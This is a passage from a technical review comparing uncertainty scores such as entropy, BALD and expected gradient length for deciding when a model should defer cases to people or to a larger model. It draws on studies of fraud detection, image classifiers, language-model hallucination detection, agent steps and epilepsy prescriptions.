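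Supporters of uncertainty scores reply that their method avoids these problems because it has no model of the reviewer to go out of date. A compromise is to give the learned rule an uncertainty estimate as input. In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) trained 50 networks for each of four diagnostic tasks. They fed the networks' predictions and two entropy scores into another network, which either gave a diagnosis or deferred. When diagnosing heart attacks, this system deferred 38% of patients, while an ordinary learned rule had to defer 55% to reach the same F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) on the patients it kept. For fluid around the lungs, the figures were 36% and 69%.

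These savings are large, but the ordinary rule used only one network, so some of the gain may come from averaging 50. For heart attacks, deferring directly by the entropy of the 50 networks' votes did nearly as well as the combined system (51% deferred against 49% at a higher F1 score). Liu and colleagues also had no data on doctors' decisions and gave every deferral the same penalty. Their experiment therefore shows that uncertainty helps predict the model's errors, but not whether it helps predict when a doctor would do better.

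The most direct test of the reply comes from Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should switch between deferral policies according to its epistemic uncertainty. Pearson (2024) describes the method and experiments in a thesis with the same title. For each class, the system estimates how densely the training data cover the region around a new input, and it sets a density threshold that a chosen share of held-out examples from that class would pass. If the input falls below the threshold for every class, the system treats it as unfamiliar and sends it to an expert, preferring those with the best average record. For any other input, it compares the estimated accuracy of the model and of each expert on that input.

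A second method still compares the model's confidence with each expert's estimated accuracy on every input. When an input is unfamiliar, it lowers the model's confidence and moves each expert's estimated accuracy towards that expert's overall average.

Pearson tested these methods on applications for bank accounts that an alert system had flagged as suspicious. Random changes corrupted 20% of the test records. The table gives the weighted number of errors per 100 applications when the system deferred 40% of them to five simulated experts, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a false alarm as 0.056.

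| Corrupted fields | Switching | Adjusted comparison | Ordinary learned deferral | Deferral by density alone | Random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical only | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Categorical only | 4.81 | 4.80 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
| All, low noise | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| All, medium noise | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| All, high noise | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

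With high noise, switching cost 18% less than ordinary learned deferral. It made almost no difference when only the numerical fields were corrupted. Switching did better with high noise than with medium noise, probably because badly corrupted records are easier to recognize.

Pearson also compared the two simpler policies over a wider range of settings. In the three milder kinds of corruption, learned deferral did better than deferral by density about 94% of the time when the system deferred 40% or 50% of cases. With medium or high noise, deferral by density did better about 78% of the time. This supports the claim that a learned comparison becomes unreliable when the inputs change, but the gap between the two policies at high noise is small in the table (5.89 against 5.75).

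The experts were simulated, so their ability to cope with corrupted records reflects the design of the simulation. Random corruption is also easier to detect than a fraudster who imitates an honest customer, because the density estimate would rate the fraudster's application as typical. The score that did well under heavy noise measures how unusual an input is, so it is similar to the density ratio for OOD detection. Pearson's comparison didn't include entropy, BALD or EGL. It gives an operator a reason to add a check for unfamiliar inputs to a learned deferral rule, but not to use an acquisition criterion as that check.

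## Do the criteria pick out the same inputs? Tests on image classifiers

Scores that select different inputs in a constructed problem could still select the same real photographs. An unusual camera angle, for example, might make a picture unfamiliar, hard to classify and worth labelling. If such overlap were typical, an operator could use any of the scores to choose cases for review.

Paplhám and colleagues looked for such agreement with fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty, including deep ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation. Each method produces predictions and a score for epistemic uncertainty. For ensembles, dropout and other methods that average several predictions, this score is BALD. The main test used CIFAR-10 and its relabelled version CIFAR-10H, and measured how well each method's score did at four tasks:

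- **Active learning.** Starting from 1,000 labelled photographs, the score chose 1,000 more in each of nine rounds, with a new network trained after each round. The result is the average accuracy over the rounds.
- **OOD detection.** The result is the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from similar ones in other classes ("near") or from digits, house numbers, textures and scenes ("far").
- **Selective prediction.** The result is the rescaled area under the risk–coverage curve (0 is the best order, 1 a random one).
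- **Regret.** This uses the same rescaled area, with regret in place of risk.

They then ranked the methods on each task and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They repeated the comparison on DCIC, a group of image datasets from fields such as microscopy and plankton research, and on APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs with several people's guesses of each subject's age.

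| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Regret and OOD detection, near | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
| Regret and OOD detection, far | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning and OOD detection, far | 0.35 | −0.21 | 0.31 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret, two training runs | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

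The last row shows that the regret rankings were fairly stable. The DCIC medians leave out three datasets where they weren't.

How well a method's score chooses training examples is therefore almost useless for predicting how well it finds avoidable errors. On CIFAR-10, a deep ensemble ranked first of the fourteen methods at active learning but eighth at regret. Supporters of a separate deferral criterion would predict this difference. The methods ranked in nearly the same order on selective prediction and regret, the two tasks closest to deferral.

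The correlation between regret and selective prediction was not always high. On Treeversity#6, a DCIC dataset of tree species, it was 0.98 for networks trained on one label per image. It fell to 0.25 for networks trained on all the annotators' votes, because much less of their remaining risk was avoidable.

### How much the rankings can show

With fourteen methods, a correlation must reach about 0.53 to differ significantly from zero. The approximate 95% interval around 0.18 runs from −0.4 to 0.65, so the CIFAR-10H result alone doesn't rule out moderate agreement. The near-zero results on the other datasets make moderate agreement less likely, but they come from mostly the same methods.

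Results on the active learning task also depend on more than the score, because each method retrained its own kind of network and some networks learn poorly from few labels. One Bayesian neural network ranked fourth on regret but last on active learning, with an average accuracy of 62%. Its accuracy was 61% when examples were chosen for labeling by its aleatoric or total uncertainty instead, so its low rank probably reflects the network more than the choice of examples.

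Regret depends on the loss used to measure it. Besides log loss, Paplhám and colleagues used the 0/1 loss, which counts only whether the chosen label is right, and the Brier loss, which is the squared error in the probabilities. The regret rankings under any two of the three losses correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44, and the best method under log loss was thirteenth under the Brier loss. An operator who wants to defer avoidable errors therefore has to choose a loss first.

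The regret results also cover only images from the same source as the training data. This limits what they show about DDU, a method that scores an image by how rare its features are among the training images. On DCIC, DDU had the highest average AUROC for OOD detection, 0.921, but its average regret area was 0.949, close to that of a random order. A density score like this can be good at detecting images from other sources but of little help in finding avoidable errors on images from the same source. An operator who expects both problems has a reason to keep the two checks separate.

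### BALD and entropy on the same photographs

Paplhám and colleagues also report figures from the same networks that indicate whether reviewers would get the same photographs under BALD and entropy, which a ranking of methods doesn't show. Over the 10,000 test photographs, the rank correlation between entropy's two parts, BALD and the aleatoric estimate, was 0.77 for a deep ensemble, 0.81 for dropout at a rate of 10%, and 0.92 for a last-layer Laplace approximation. So reviewers would probably get many of the same photographs under either score.

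Where they differ, BALD should have the advantage at finding regret, since it is the model's own estimate of expected regret under log loss. It didn't:

| Method | Regret area, BALD | Regret area, entropy | Active learning accuracy, BALD | Active learning accuracy, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.478 | 0.450 | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| Dropout, 10% | 0.540 | 0.501 | 78.6% | 78.7% |
| Dropout, 50% | 0.557 | 0.518 | 77.7% | 78.7% |
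| Laplace, last layer | 0.476 | 0.466 | 77.5% | 78.6% |

Lower areas are better. Total uncertainty ranked the photographs by regret better than the epistemic score did for twelve of the fourteen methods, and tied with it for the other two. Many of the gaps are about as small as the variation between training runs, but none favours the epistemic score. One likely reason is that the true aleatoric part and the true regret were strongly correlated on these photographs, at 0.87. The networks made their avoidable errors mostly on ambiguous images, so subtracting the estimated ambiguity removed information that helped predict regret.

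The difference was much larger under the 0/1 loss, where the epistemic score is zero whenever all the sampled predictions favour the same class. Many photographs can tie at zero, so the system has to order them at random. For the deep ensemble, the regret area was 0.347 with this score and 0.066 with one minus the probability of the top class. For the Laplace approximation, the areas were 0.969 and 0.103.

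These results favour plain predictive uncertainty over BALD, even on the task that suits BALD best. The aleatoric part may still matter on other datasets. On the DCIC datasets, the correlation between true ambiguity and true regret was lower (0.12 to 0.68 for networks trained on one label per image), so subtracting ambiguity could change the review queue more.

In the table, BALD and entropy chose about equally useful training examples. With the network used for the Laplace approximation and 10% dropout, random selection reached 77.6%, so neither BALD nor entropy improved on that by more than about one percentage point.

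### Choosing labels by the true regret

The earlier finding that standard scores usually choose better training examples than true regret comes from a test in which Paplhám and colleagues requested labels for the images where the current model's true regret was highest. They could calculate true regret because DCIC and APPA-REAL have several human labels for every image in the training pool. No operator could do this in practice, because it requires the labels in advance.

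On seven DCIC datasets, the network started with up to 500 labelled images and received up to 500 more in each of eight rounds. When each new image came with all its annotators' votes, choosing images by true regret gave an average accuracy within 3% of random selection, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. When each image came with one label, true regret did worse than random selection in every run on six of the seven datasets. Across both kinds of label, a standard score from the same network, such as entropy or BALD, beat true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons.

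The next table shows the accuracies on the four datasets where the researchers compared all these options using one label per image. The best standard score is the best of nine, picked after the results were known.

| Dataset | Random, average | True regret, average | Best standard score, average | Random, last round | True regret, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiceBone | 77.1% | 77.5% | 79.1% | 78.0% | 80.4% |
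| Pig | 51.0% | 47.7% | 51.3% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Plankton | 87.2% | 85.6% | 88.7% | 87.5% | 89.9% |
| Turkey | 81.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% | 82.9% | 85.5% |

True regret looks better in the last two columns than in the averages. By the final round, the model trained on high-regret images was more accurate on all four datasets than the one trained on random images. Its poor results came from earlier rounds. A model trained on few labels makes large errors on many images, including unusual ones that resemble hardly any others, so learning from its largest errors may at first do little to improve its accuracy on other images. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the difference between regret on one image and expected error reduction over all images.

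Choosing images by their true ambiguity did even worse. With one label per image, it fell below random selection in every run on all seven datasets. This supports the old criticism that active learning shouldn't use labels on noise. A model's entropy is evidently not the same as true ambiguity, because choosing by entropy gave the best result on MiceBone.

The results were different on APPA-REAL, where the network predicted apparent age, starting from 100 labelled faces and adding 100 in each of ten rounds. When each face came with all its votes, choosing by true regret led to a smaller average error than random selection for all fourteen methods, with a median improvement of 2.8%. For the deep ensemble, the error was 6.32 years with random selection, 6.12 with true regret and 6.09 with the ensemble's own epistemic score. Ten of the fourteen methods did better with their own epistemic or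 total score than with true regret.

With one label per face, selecting by true regret gave a median improvement of 7.5% over random selection, and it now did better than the method's own epistemic score for ten of the fourteen methods. But it failed badly for the Laplace version, whose average error was 7.3 years with random selection, 17.4 with its epistemic score and 26.9 with true regret.

On APPA-REAL, the new labels changed only a small final part of the network, and ages lie on a scale. Correcting a large error on one face may therefore have improved predictions for similar faces more than correcting one plankton image improved predictions for the others. Whatever the reason, true regret isn't always a bad criterion for choosing training examples.

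Still, the DCIC results are a problem for anyone who wants to use BALD for both deferral and choosing training examples. If BALD measured avoidable error perfectly, it would be the ideal score for one kind of deferral, but on most of these datasets it would choose worse training examples than ordinary scores do.

A further comparison covered 31 ways of choosing which CIFAR-10 images to label for the same kind of network. Better choices reduced the number of avoidable errors but did not make the remaining ones much easier to identify for deferral. Methods that led to higher accuracy also tended to lead to lower average regret under log loss, with a correlation of 0.76. Accuracy was only weakly correlated (0.17) with how well a dropout-based score ranked the retrained models' regret.

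### Expected gradient length on unfamiliar images

The benchmark's fourteen methods don't include expected gradient length (EGL), which scores an input by the length of its gradient. In 2022, Igoe and colleagues tested how well EGL detects unfamiliar images. They used networks trained on handwritten digits, house numbers or CIFAR-10, and tested each one on images from the other two sources. They repeated the test with a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using photographs of other species, scenes and textures as the unfamiliar images.

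For the last layer, EGL is proportional to the feature norm times the spread of the probabilities, $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$. This makes it possible to check what each factor contributes. The comparison also included GradNorm, which measures the gradient towards a target that treats all classes alike, and the energy score,

$$\log \sum_k e^{z_k},$$

where $z_k$ is the number that the last layer computes for class $k$. Energy contains information that the probabilities lose, because adding the same amount to every $z_k$ changes the energy but not the probabilities. The table gives the average AUROC.

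| Score | Small datasets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Spread alone | 0.933 | 0.799 |
| EGL, last layer | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| GradNorm | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| Energy alone | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| Feature norm × energy | 0.896 | 0.879 |

On the small datasets, EGL did slightly worse than its spread term, which needs no gradient. It beat the spread term in only one of the six pairings, where the network was trained on house numbers and the unfamiliar inputs were handwritten digits (0.840 against 0.813). On ImageNet, EGL did far worse than every other score in the table, although multiplying by the feature norm clearly improved the energy score.

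Igoe and colleagues could not explain the ImageNet result but suspected that it had to do with the large number of classes. A possible reason, inferred from the formula, is that EGL's two factors conflict, as noted earlier, because unfamiliar images tend to raise the spread but lower the feature norm.

Having more classes could make the conflict worse. A prediction divided evenly over 10 classes has a spread of 0.9, and one divided evenly over 100 classes has a spread of 0.99. The second prediction is far less certain, but its spread is only 10% larger, so a feature norm 10% smaller is enough to cancel the difference. Among photographs with very uncertain predictions, the order may then depend mostly on the feature norm, which ranks them in the wrong direction.

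Replacing the spread with one minus the spread tests the idea that EGL's two factors oppose each other, because both factors are then lower for unfamiliar images. For the CIFAR-10 network and pictures of house numbers, this version of EGL had an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.944 for the spread alone and 0.919 for the original EGL, which fits the explanation well. On ImageNet, however, it averaged only 0.748, which was better than the original's 0.694 but worse than the spread alone. Opposing factors can therefore explain at most part of EGL's failure.

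### Do gradients from the whole network help?

Using the gradients of the whole network instead of only the last layer hardly changed EGL's average on the small datasets (0.926 against 0.925). The feature-extraction hypothesis predicts large changes in the earlier layers, so leaving them out could have put EGL at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues had found that GradNorm did worse on ImageNet with all the parameters (81.1%) than with the last layer alone (86.3%).

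Igoe and colleagues considered why such tests might be unfair. A network can fit a label for a single image by almost any change that moves its output on that image, without learning features that work on other images. They therefore designed a harder task. For each test image, they added its log loss to the log losses on one training image from every class and measured the gradient of the total. They averaged the gradient's length over the labels that were possible according to the model. To do well on this task, the network has to fit the new image's label and still classify the training images correctly. If missing features cause long gradients, the whole network's gradient should be more informative on this task than the last layer's.

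The result was the opposite, with an average AUROC of 0.787 for the whole network and 0.925 for the last layer. But the gap comes entirely from one of the three networks:

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Whole network | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Digits | 0.843 | 0.851 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.947 | 0.922 |
| Digits | House numbers | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 | 0.950 | 0.963 |
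| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.505 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | Digits | 0.502 | 0.921 |

With the CIFAR-10 network, the whole-network score was no better than chance. In the other four pairings, both versions averaged about 0.93. Perhaps the gradients from the ten training images outweighed the gradient from the new one in the CIFAR-10 network. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that earlier layers make the score worse. It is reasonable evidence that they add little, which is still a problem for the view that EGL detects missing features.

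These results give little reason to use EGL instead of plain uncertainty for deferral on images. The evidence is indirect, because Igoe and colleagues measured whether a score recognized images from another source, not whether it found the model's errors. On familiar images with similar feature norms, EGL would rank outputs almost exactly as the spread term does. It might therefore find errors well, but an operator would gain nothing from calculating the gradient.

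### Using gradients to remove features

The detector in *Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) uses gradients differently. It is based on the idea that an unfamiliar image may get a confident prediction because a few of its features happen to match a class. The method finds the features to which the predicted class's $z_k$ is most sensitive, sets the top 5% of them to zero, estimates the new outputs and calculates their energy. If the confidence depended on those few features, the energy should drop sharply. It should drop less for a familiar image, which should have more features supporting its class.

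With a network trained on CIFAR-10, the method had an average AUROC of 98.0% over six sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 94.6% for ordinary energy and 97.2% for the best competing method. With CIFAR-100, the three figures were 93.6%, 81.2% and 92.5%. So gradients can help recognize unfamiliar images.

This gives little support to EGL, however, because the method uses gradients to decide which features to remove and never uses their length as the score. If the features feed directly into the last layer, the gradient is that layer's weights for the predicted class, so its length is the same for every image the network assigns to that class, familiar or not. Gu and colleagues also did not list GradNorm or EGL among the methods they compared. Like Igoe and colleagues, they tested the detection of unfamiliar images, so neither study shows how many of the model's mistakes a reviewer would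 catch.

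## Do the criteria find the errors of language models?

Operators of language models usually want to know which answers are wrong. They can't apply the usual formulas directly, because entropy, BALD and expected gradient length (EGL) all sum over a list of possible labels, and nobody can list every possible answer to a question.

### What changes when the output is text

A classifier gives one set of probabilities over fixed labels, while a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and produces a new set of probabilities at every step. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, say that uncertainty scores for classifiers don't carry over to language models because of these differences.

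The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer can have a low probability even when each of its tokens has a fairly high one. At 0.9 per token, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35. The perplexity score corrects for length by averaging the negative log probability over the tokens, which gives 0.105 for both answers.

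Answers with different tokens can also have the same meaning, as with "10 cents" and "$0.10", an example from *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026). Conversely, *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be sharp while the system remains unsure about whatever matters for its next decision.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty over meanings:

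1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, treating two answers as equivalent if each implies the other.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and we ask a model for the price of the ball, which is 5 cents. Of ten sampled answers, four are "10 cents", four are "$0.10" and two are "5 cents". Using these frequencies as probabilities, the entropy over wordings is 1.05 nats and the entropy over meanings, or semantic entropy, is 0.50 nats. Semantic entropy describes the model's uncertainty better, but it also makes the model's most common answer, which is wrong, look safer.

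Semantic entropy is computed from a single model, so it doesn't measure disagreement between plausible models as BALD does. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes it as aleatoric uncertainty under the given model. That label can mislead, because a model that doesn't know someone's birth year may spread its answers over several years even though only one is right. For deferral, semantic entropy is best seen as ordinary predictive uncertainty over the meanings of answers.

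Another approach is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using the probability that the model gives to "True", called P(True). The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. They judged their answers even better when they could consider several of their own sampled answers before judging one.

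When a language model works as an agent, it chooses one action after another, and an early mistake affects the later actions. If a task has 50 steps that must all be right, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the task only 36% of the time, assuming independent errors. A useful score would flag the early mistake before later steps depend on it.

### Gradient length and wrong answers

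EGL averages the gradient's length over all possible labels. For text, Grünefeld and colleagues use only the answer that the model gave. They average the probabilities of its $T$ tokens and take the squared length of the gradient:

$$\left\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right\rVert^2.$$

This extends their earlier argument for replacing the parameter covariance with the identity matrix. The score differs from EGL but ranks inputs identically when there are only two possible answers, each one token long. The two probabilities then sum to one, so their gradients have equal length. Grünefeld and colleagues also compute an aleatoric term, the average of $p(1-p)$ over the tokens, which needs no gradient.

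The tests of these scores used four fairly small models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4. The questions came from two benchmarks. TriviaQA covers facts, such as the title of Michael Jackson's 1988 autobiography. TruthfulQA covers topics that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. Another language model judged whether each answer matched a reference answer. The table gives the average AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones.

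| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Aleatoric term | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Squared gradient length | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Gradient and aleatoric term together | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The gradient alone performed close to chance on both benchmarks. Adding it to the aleatoric term raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA by about 0.03, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.054. On TriviaQA the gain was 0.006, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the combined score's success therefore comes from the token probabilities.

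This result counts against the idea that errors come from gaps in what a model has learned. Kang and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is closely tied to hallucination (plausible but false or unsupported output), because a model that has to answer without enough knowledge is more likely to make something up. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that factual errors often have another cause. A model may have memorized a distorted fact as firmly as a true one, in which case neither its probabilities nor its gradients will reveal the error. On TruthfulQA, training may have given the model some support for both the popular answer and the true one, which would make its uncertainty easier to detect.

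That explanation fits the averages better than it fits the individual models. For Phi-4, the gradient's AUROC was 0.63 on TruthfulQA but 0.42 on TriviaQA, which is worse than chance. For Llama 2, adding the gradient to the aleatoric term lowered the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.61 to 0.58.

P(True) showed the reverse pattern, doing best on factual recall and poorly on misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception will probably also assign it a high probability of being true. P(True) and the gradient were only weakly correlated (between −0.10 and −0.27, depending on the model and benchmark), so a system that used both might catch errors that one alone would miss.

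Grünefeld and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the scores of three models and tested it on the fourth. The average AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.49, whether or not they included the aleatoric term or corrected for the size of the parameters. For Phi-4, the gradient alone had an AUROC of 0.37 on TruthfulQA and 0.40 on TriviaQA, so the relationship learned from the other three models was reversed. An operator would need answers from the model in use, already marked right or wrong, to find out whether a long gradient suggests an error.

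### A detector trained on gradient directions

Gradients can still contain useful information in their direction. Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, use it as follows:

1. Give the model a question followed by a fixed reply, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", and compute the gradient of the log loss on that reply in each layer.
2. Repeat this for many questions with known outcomes. Average the gradients separately for questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer.
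3. For a new question, measure how closely its gradient points in the direction of each average.
4. Feed these similarities into a small network that has learned to predict the outcome.

The comparison discards the gradient's length, which is the only thing expected gradient length (EGL) uses. Across eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions, the method's AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was between 0.78 and 0.86. On TriviaQA, the method beat the model's own confidence by 0.07 to 0.08 and semantic entropy by 0.05 to 0.07.

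*Grad Detect* is a trained error detector, so its success isn't evidence for using an acquisition criterion. It learns from labelled mistakes which directions are associated with errors, and it doesn't estimate how much the model would learn from a new label. It also doesn't use the answer, so two different answers from the model to the same question would get the same score.

The labelled and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so it is also unclear how well such a detector works on unfamiliar kinds of question. The 2022 Anthropic paper trained a comparable predictor of whether a model knows the answer. The predictor generalized partly to new tasks, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on them.

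Kamat and colleagues' 0.86 in *Grad Detect* should not be compared with Grünefeld and colleagues' 0.52, because the two papers report different results even for the standard methods. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 for Grünefeld and colleagues and 0.74 to 0.81 for Kamat and colleagues. Asking the model to judge itself had an AUROC of 0.69 for Grünefeld and colleagues and 0.52 to 0.57 for Kamat and colleagues. The papers used different models and different prompts for self-judgment. Because the two methods rank in opposite orders, neither paper can establish which is generally better at finding errors.

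### Disagreement between language models

BALD needs several plausible models, and an early attempt to get them without pretraining each one separately failed. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) worked with reward models, which predict which of two texts people will prefer. There are only two possible labels, so disagreement is as easy to compute as it is for an image classifier. They started every ensemble member from the same pretrained language model, gave each a new random last layer, and varied the weight of the training examples. When they selected 4,096 pairs of summaries for labelling, using the ensemble's disagreement worked no better than selecting at random.

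To test whether the score or the task was at fault, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a model trained on the full dataset. This gave them the true probabilities, so they could calculate the regret of every prediction under log loss. The rank correlation between regret and disagreement among the ensemble members was at most 0.36. They suspect that the members were too similar because of their shared pretraining.

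Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, studied more varied ensembles, including models trained separately from different random starting points. They measured the loss in predicting the next token, which splits neatly:

$$\text{average regret of the members} = \text{spread} + \text{regret of the pooled prediction}.$$

The spread is the loss that disappears when the ensemble members pool their predictions. It is zero if they all agree, and in the experiments it changed with model size in much the same way as BALD. Comparing the members' predictions does not reveal the pooled prediction's regret, because that regret consists of errors the members share. On input D from the earlier example, both members made the same confident mistake, so the spread is zero and the comparison reveals none of the regret.

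Both parts shrink as models grow. The spread fell roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ was between 0.08 and 0.20 depending on the family of models. The invisible part fell faster in every family, with $\gamma$ between 0.17 and 0.33.

In the Qwen family, the exponents were 0.118 and 0.276, so a model ten times larger would have 24% less spread and 47% less invisible regret. If disagreement revealed 20% of the regret in the smaller model (an illustrative figure), it would reveal about 26% in the larger one.

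This is encouraging for BALD, and so is a test on individual pieces of text. With the larger public models, the spread predicted regret better than either entropy or a detector trained on the network's internal features. But the true probabilities of real text are unknown, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used another model's predictions instead. Any error that this model shares with the ensemble doesn't count as regret. The regret also includes the spread itself, so part of the agreement between them is guaranteed.

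The estimate of the growing share depends on how much of the loss no model could avoid, which is also unknown. Next-token loss is only loosely related to wrong answers, since one false date may be a single token in a long and otherwise accurate reply. If an operator uses the pooled prediction, pooling has already removed the part of the error that shows up as disagreement, so disagreement helps a reviewer only if the members also tend to disagree where they share errors.

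Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, is more pessimistic about disagreement in large models. Suppose two models give a class a probability of 0.9 and two others give it 0.1. BALD among the four models is 0.37 nats. But if each model at 0.9 is paired with one at 0.1, both pairs average 0.5, so the pairs agree. As groups of models get larger, their averages approach the same prediction and the disagreement between groups disappears. Kirsch suggests that a large network may act like such a group, because it averages over many internal parts that differ from one another.

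The evidence comes from image models and other small networks. In an experiment with 24 networks trained on small photographs, disagreement about pictures of house numbers fell sharply as the groups grew, and the AUROC for recognizing those pictures fell slowly. Single networks trained on handwritten digits also disagreed less as they got wider, but their AUROC for recognizing pictures of clothing rose slightly. A disagreement score can therefore become much smaller and still rank inputs well. Kirsch also recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large networks into smaller ones.

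In both papers, disagreement shrinks as models grow. In the language models it fell slowly, more slowly than errors did, and came nowhere near collapsing at the sizes tested. Kirsch's result is therefore more a warning about thresholds than a reason to abandon BALD. A threshold set on a small model's disagreement would send too few cases to reviewers after the operator switched to a larger model.

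### Deferring an agent's steps

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) uses plain predictive uncertainty to decide when an agent needs help. A cheaper language model carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as heating an object and putting it in the right place. At each step it writes out its reasoning and then names an action. If the action's perplexity score is above a threshold, a larger model, not a person, chooses the action.

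The table shows the share of tasks completed when the smaller model was Qwen3-80B and the larger one was GPT-5.2. In the maze, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal.

| Who chooses the actions | Household tasks | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Random steps deferred | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Steps deferred by perplexity | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| Larger model alone | 78.3% | 99.0% |

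In the household tasks, deferring about 15% of the steps to the larger model was enough to match its performance. But deferring steps at random produced about 70% of the same gain there, and nearly 80% in the maze, so most of the improvement came from having a better model take some of the steps, regardless of which ones. Choosing the steps by perplexity added two to four percentage points over random deferral. That is about the size of the sampling error, although Piatrashyn and colleagues report that choosing by uncertainty beat random deferral with every pairing of models.

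GPT-5.2 labeled 2,411 of the smaller model's steps as right or wrong so that the scores could be compared. Averaging the entropy over the action's tokens gave an AUROC of 0.71, and perplexity gave 0.68. Both scores did worse on the written reasoning (0.60 and 0.62). Counting the different meanings among several sampled outputs reached only 0.545. Grouping by meaning may not help much when the output is a short command. Entropy found more of the wrong steps than perplexity, but perplexity led to more completed tasks, so the score that detects errors best isn't always the best one for deferral.

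In the household tasks, most deferrals came late in an episode. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the smaller model becomes less certain as it gets deeper into an unsuccessful attempt. The score may therefore react to the consequences of a mistake several steps after the mistake. The delay does little harm if the larger model can still recover, but deferring is too late if the early action was irreversible.

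Papamarkou and colleagues propose a different design, in which the software that controls the agent keeps its own estimate of how the task is going. In their example, the controller of a programming assistant estimates the probability that the code will pass its tests, updates this estimate after every message from another tool, and requests more help when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. This is close to a separate deferral criterion, but they offer an argument and a set of design patterns, without experiments showing that it works better.

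### Deferring prescriptions to specialists

In *ReDAct*, the recipient could answer any number of steps. Epilepsy specialists in Uganda, by contrast, are scarce. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied children's records from two groups of patients there. They had a language model read the clinic notes and predict which combination of anti-seizure drugs the doctor had prescribed.

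The system learns by rewriting its own instructions. Over 15 rounds, it compares its predictions for 50 patients with the actual prescriptions and revises the instructions to account for recurring errors. It then averages the predictions of the five most successful versions, and the average probability of a drug combination serves as the confidence score. This is plain predictive uncertainty from an ensemble of prompts, so the operator doesn't need to train several models.

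| Cases the system keeps | Agreement with the doctor, group A | Agreement with the doctor, group B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

It follows that the system agreed with the doctor on only about 50% of the less confident half in group A and 55% in group B. If specialists had reviewed that half, they would have seen about 83% of the disagreements in group A and 90% in group B. Group B is the stronger evidence, because the system had learned only from patients in group A.

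However, the study used past records, so no specialist reviewed the deferred cases. It also counted the doctor's prescription as correct, although a prescription can reflect which drugs are affordable or in stock, and another specialist might have chosen differently. The system predicted single drugs more accurately than combinations, so the half of cases it was confident about may be mostly simpler patients. The study shows that the score separates predictable prescriptions from unpredictable ones, but not whether specialists would improve the unpredictable ones.

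### Confident errors

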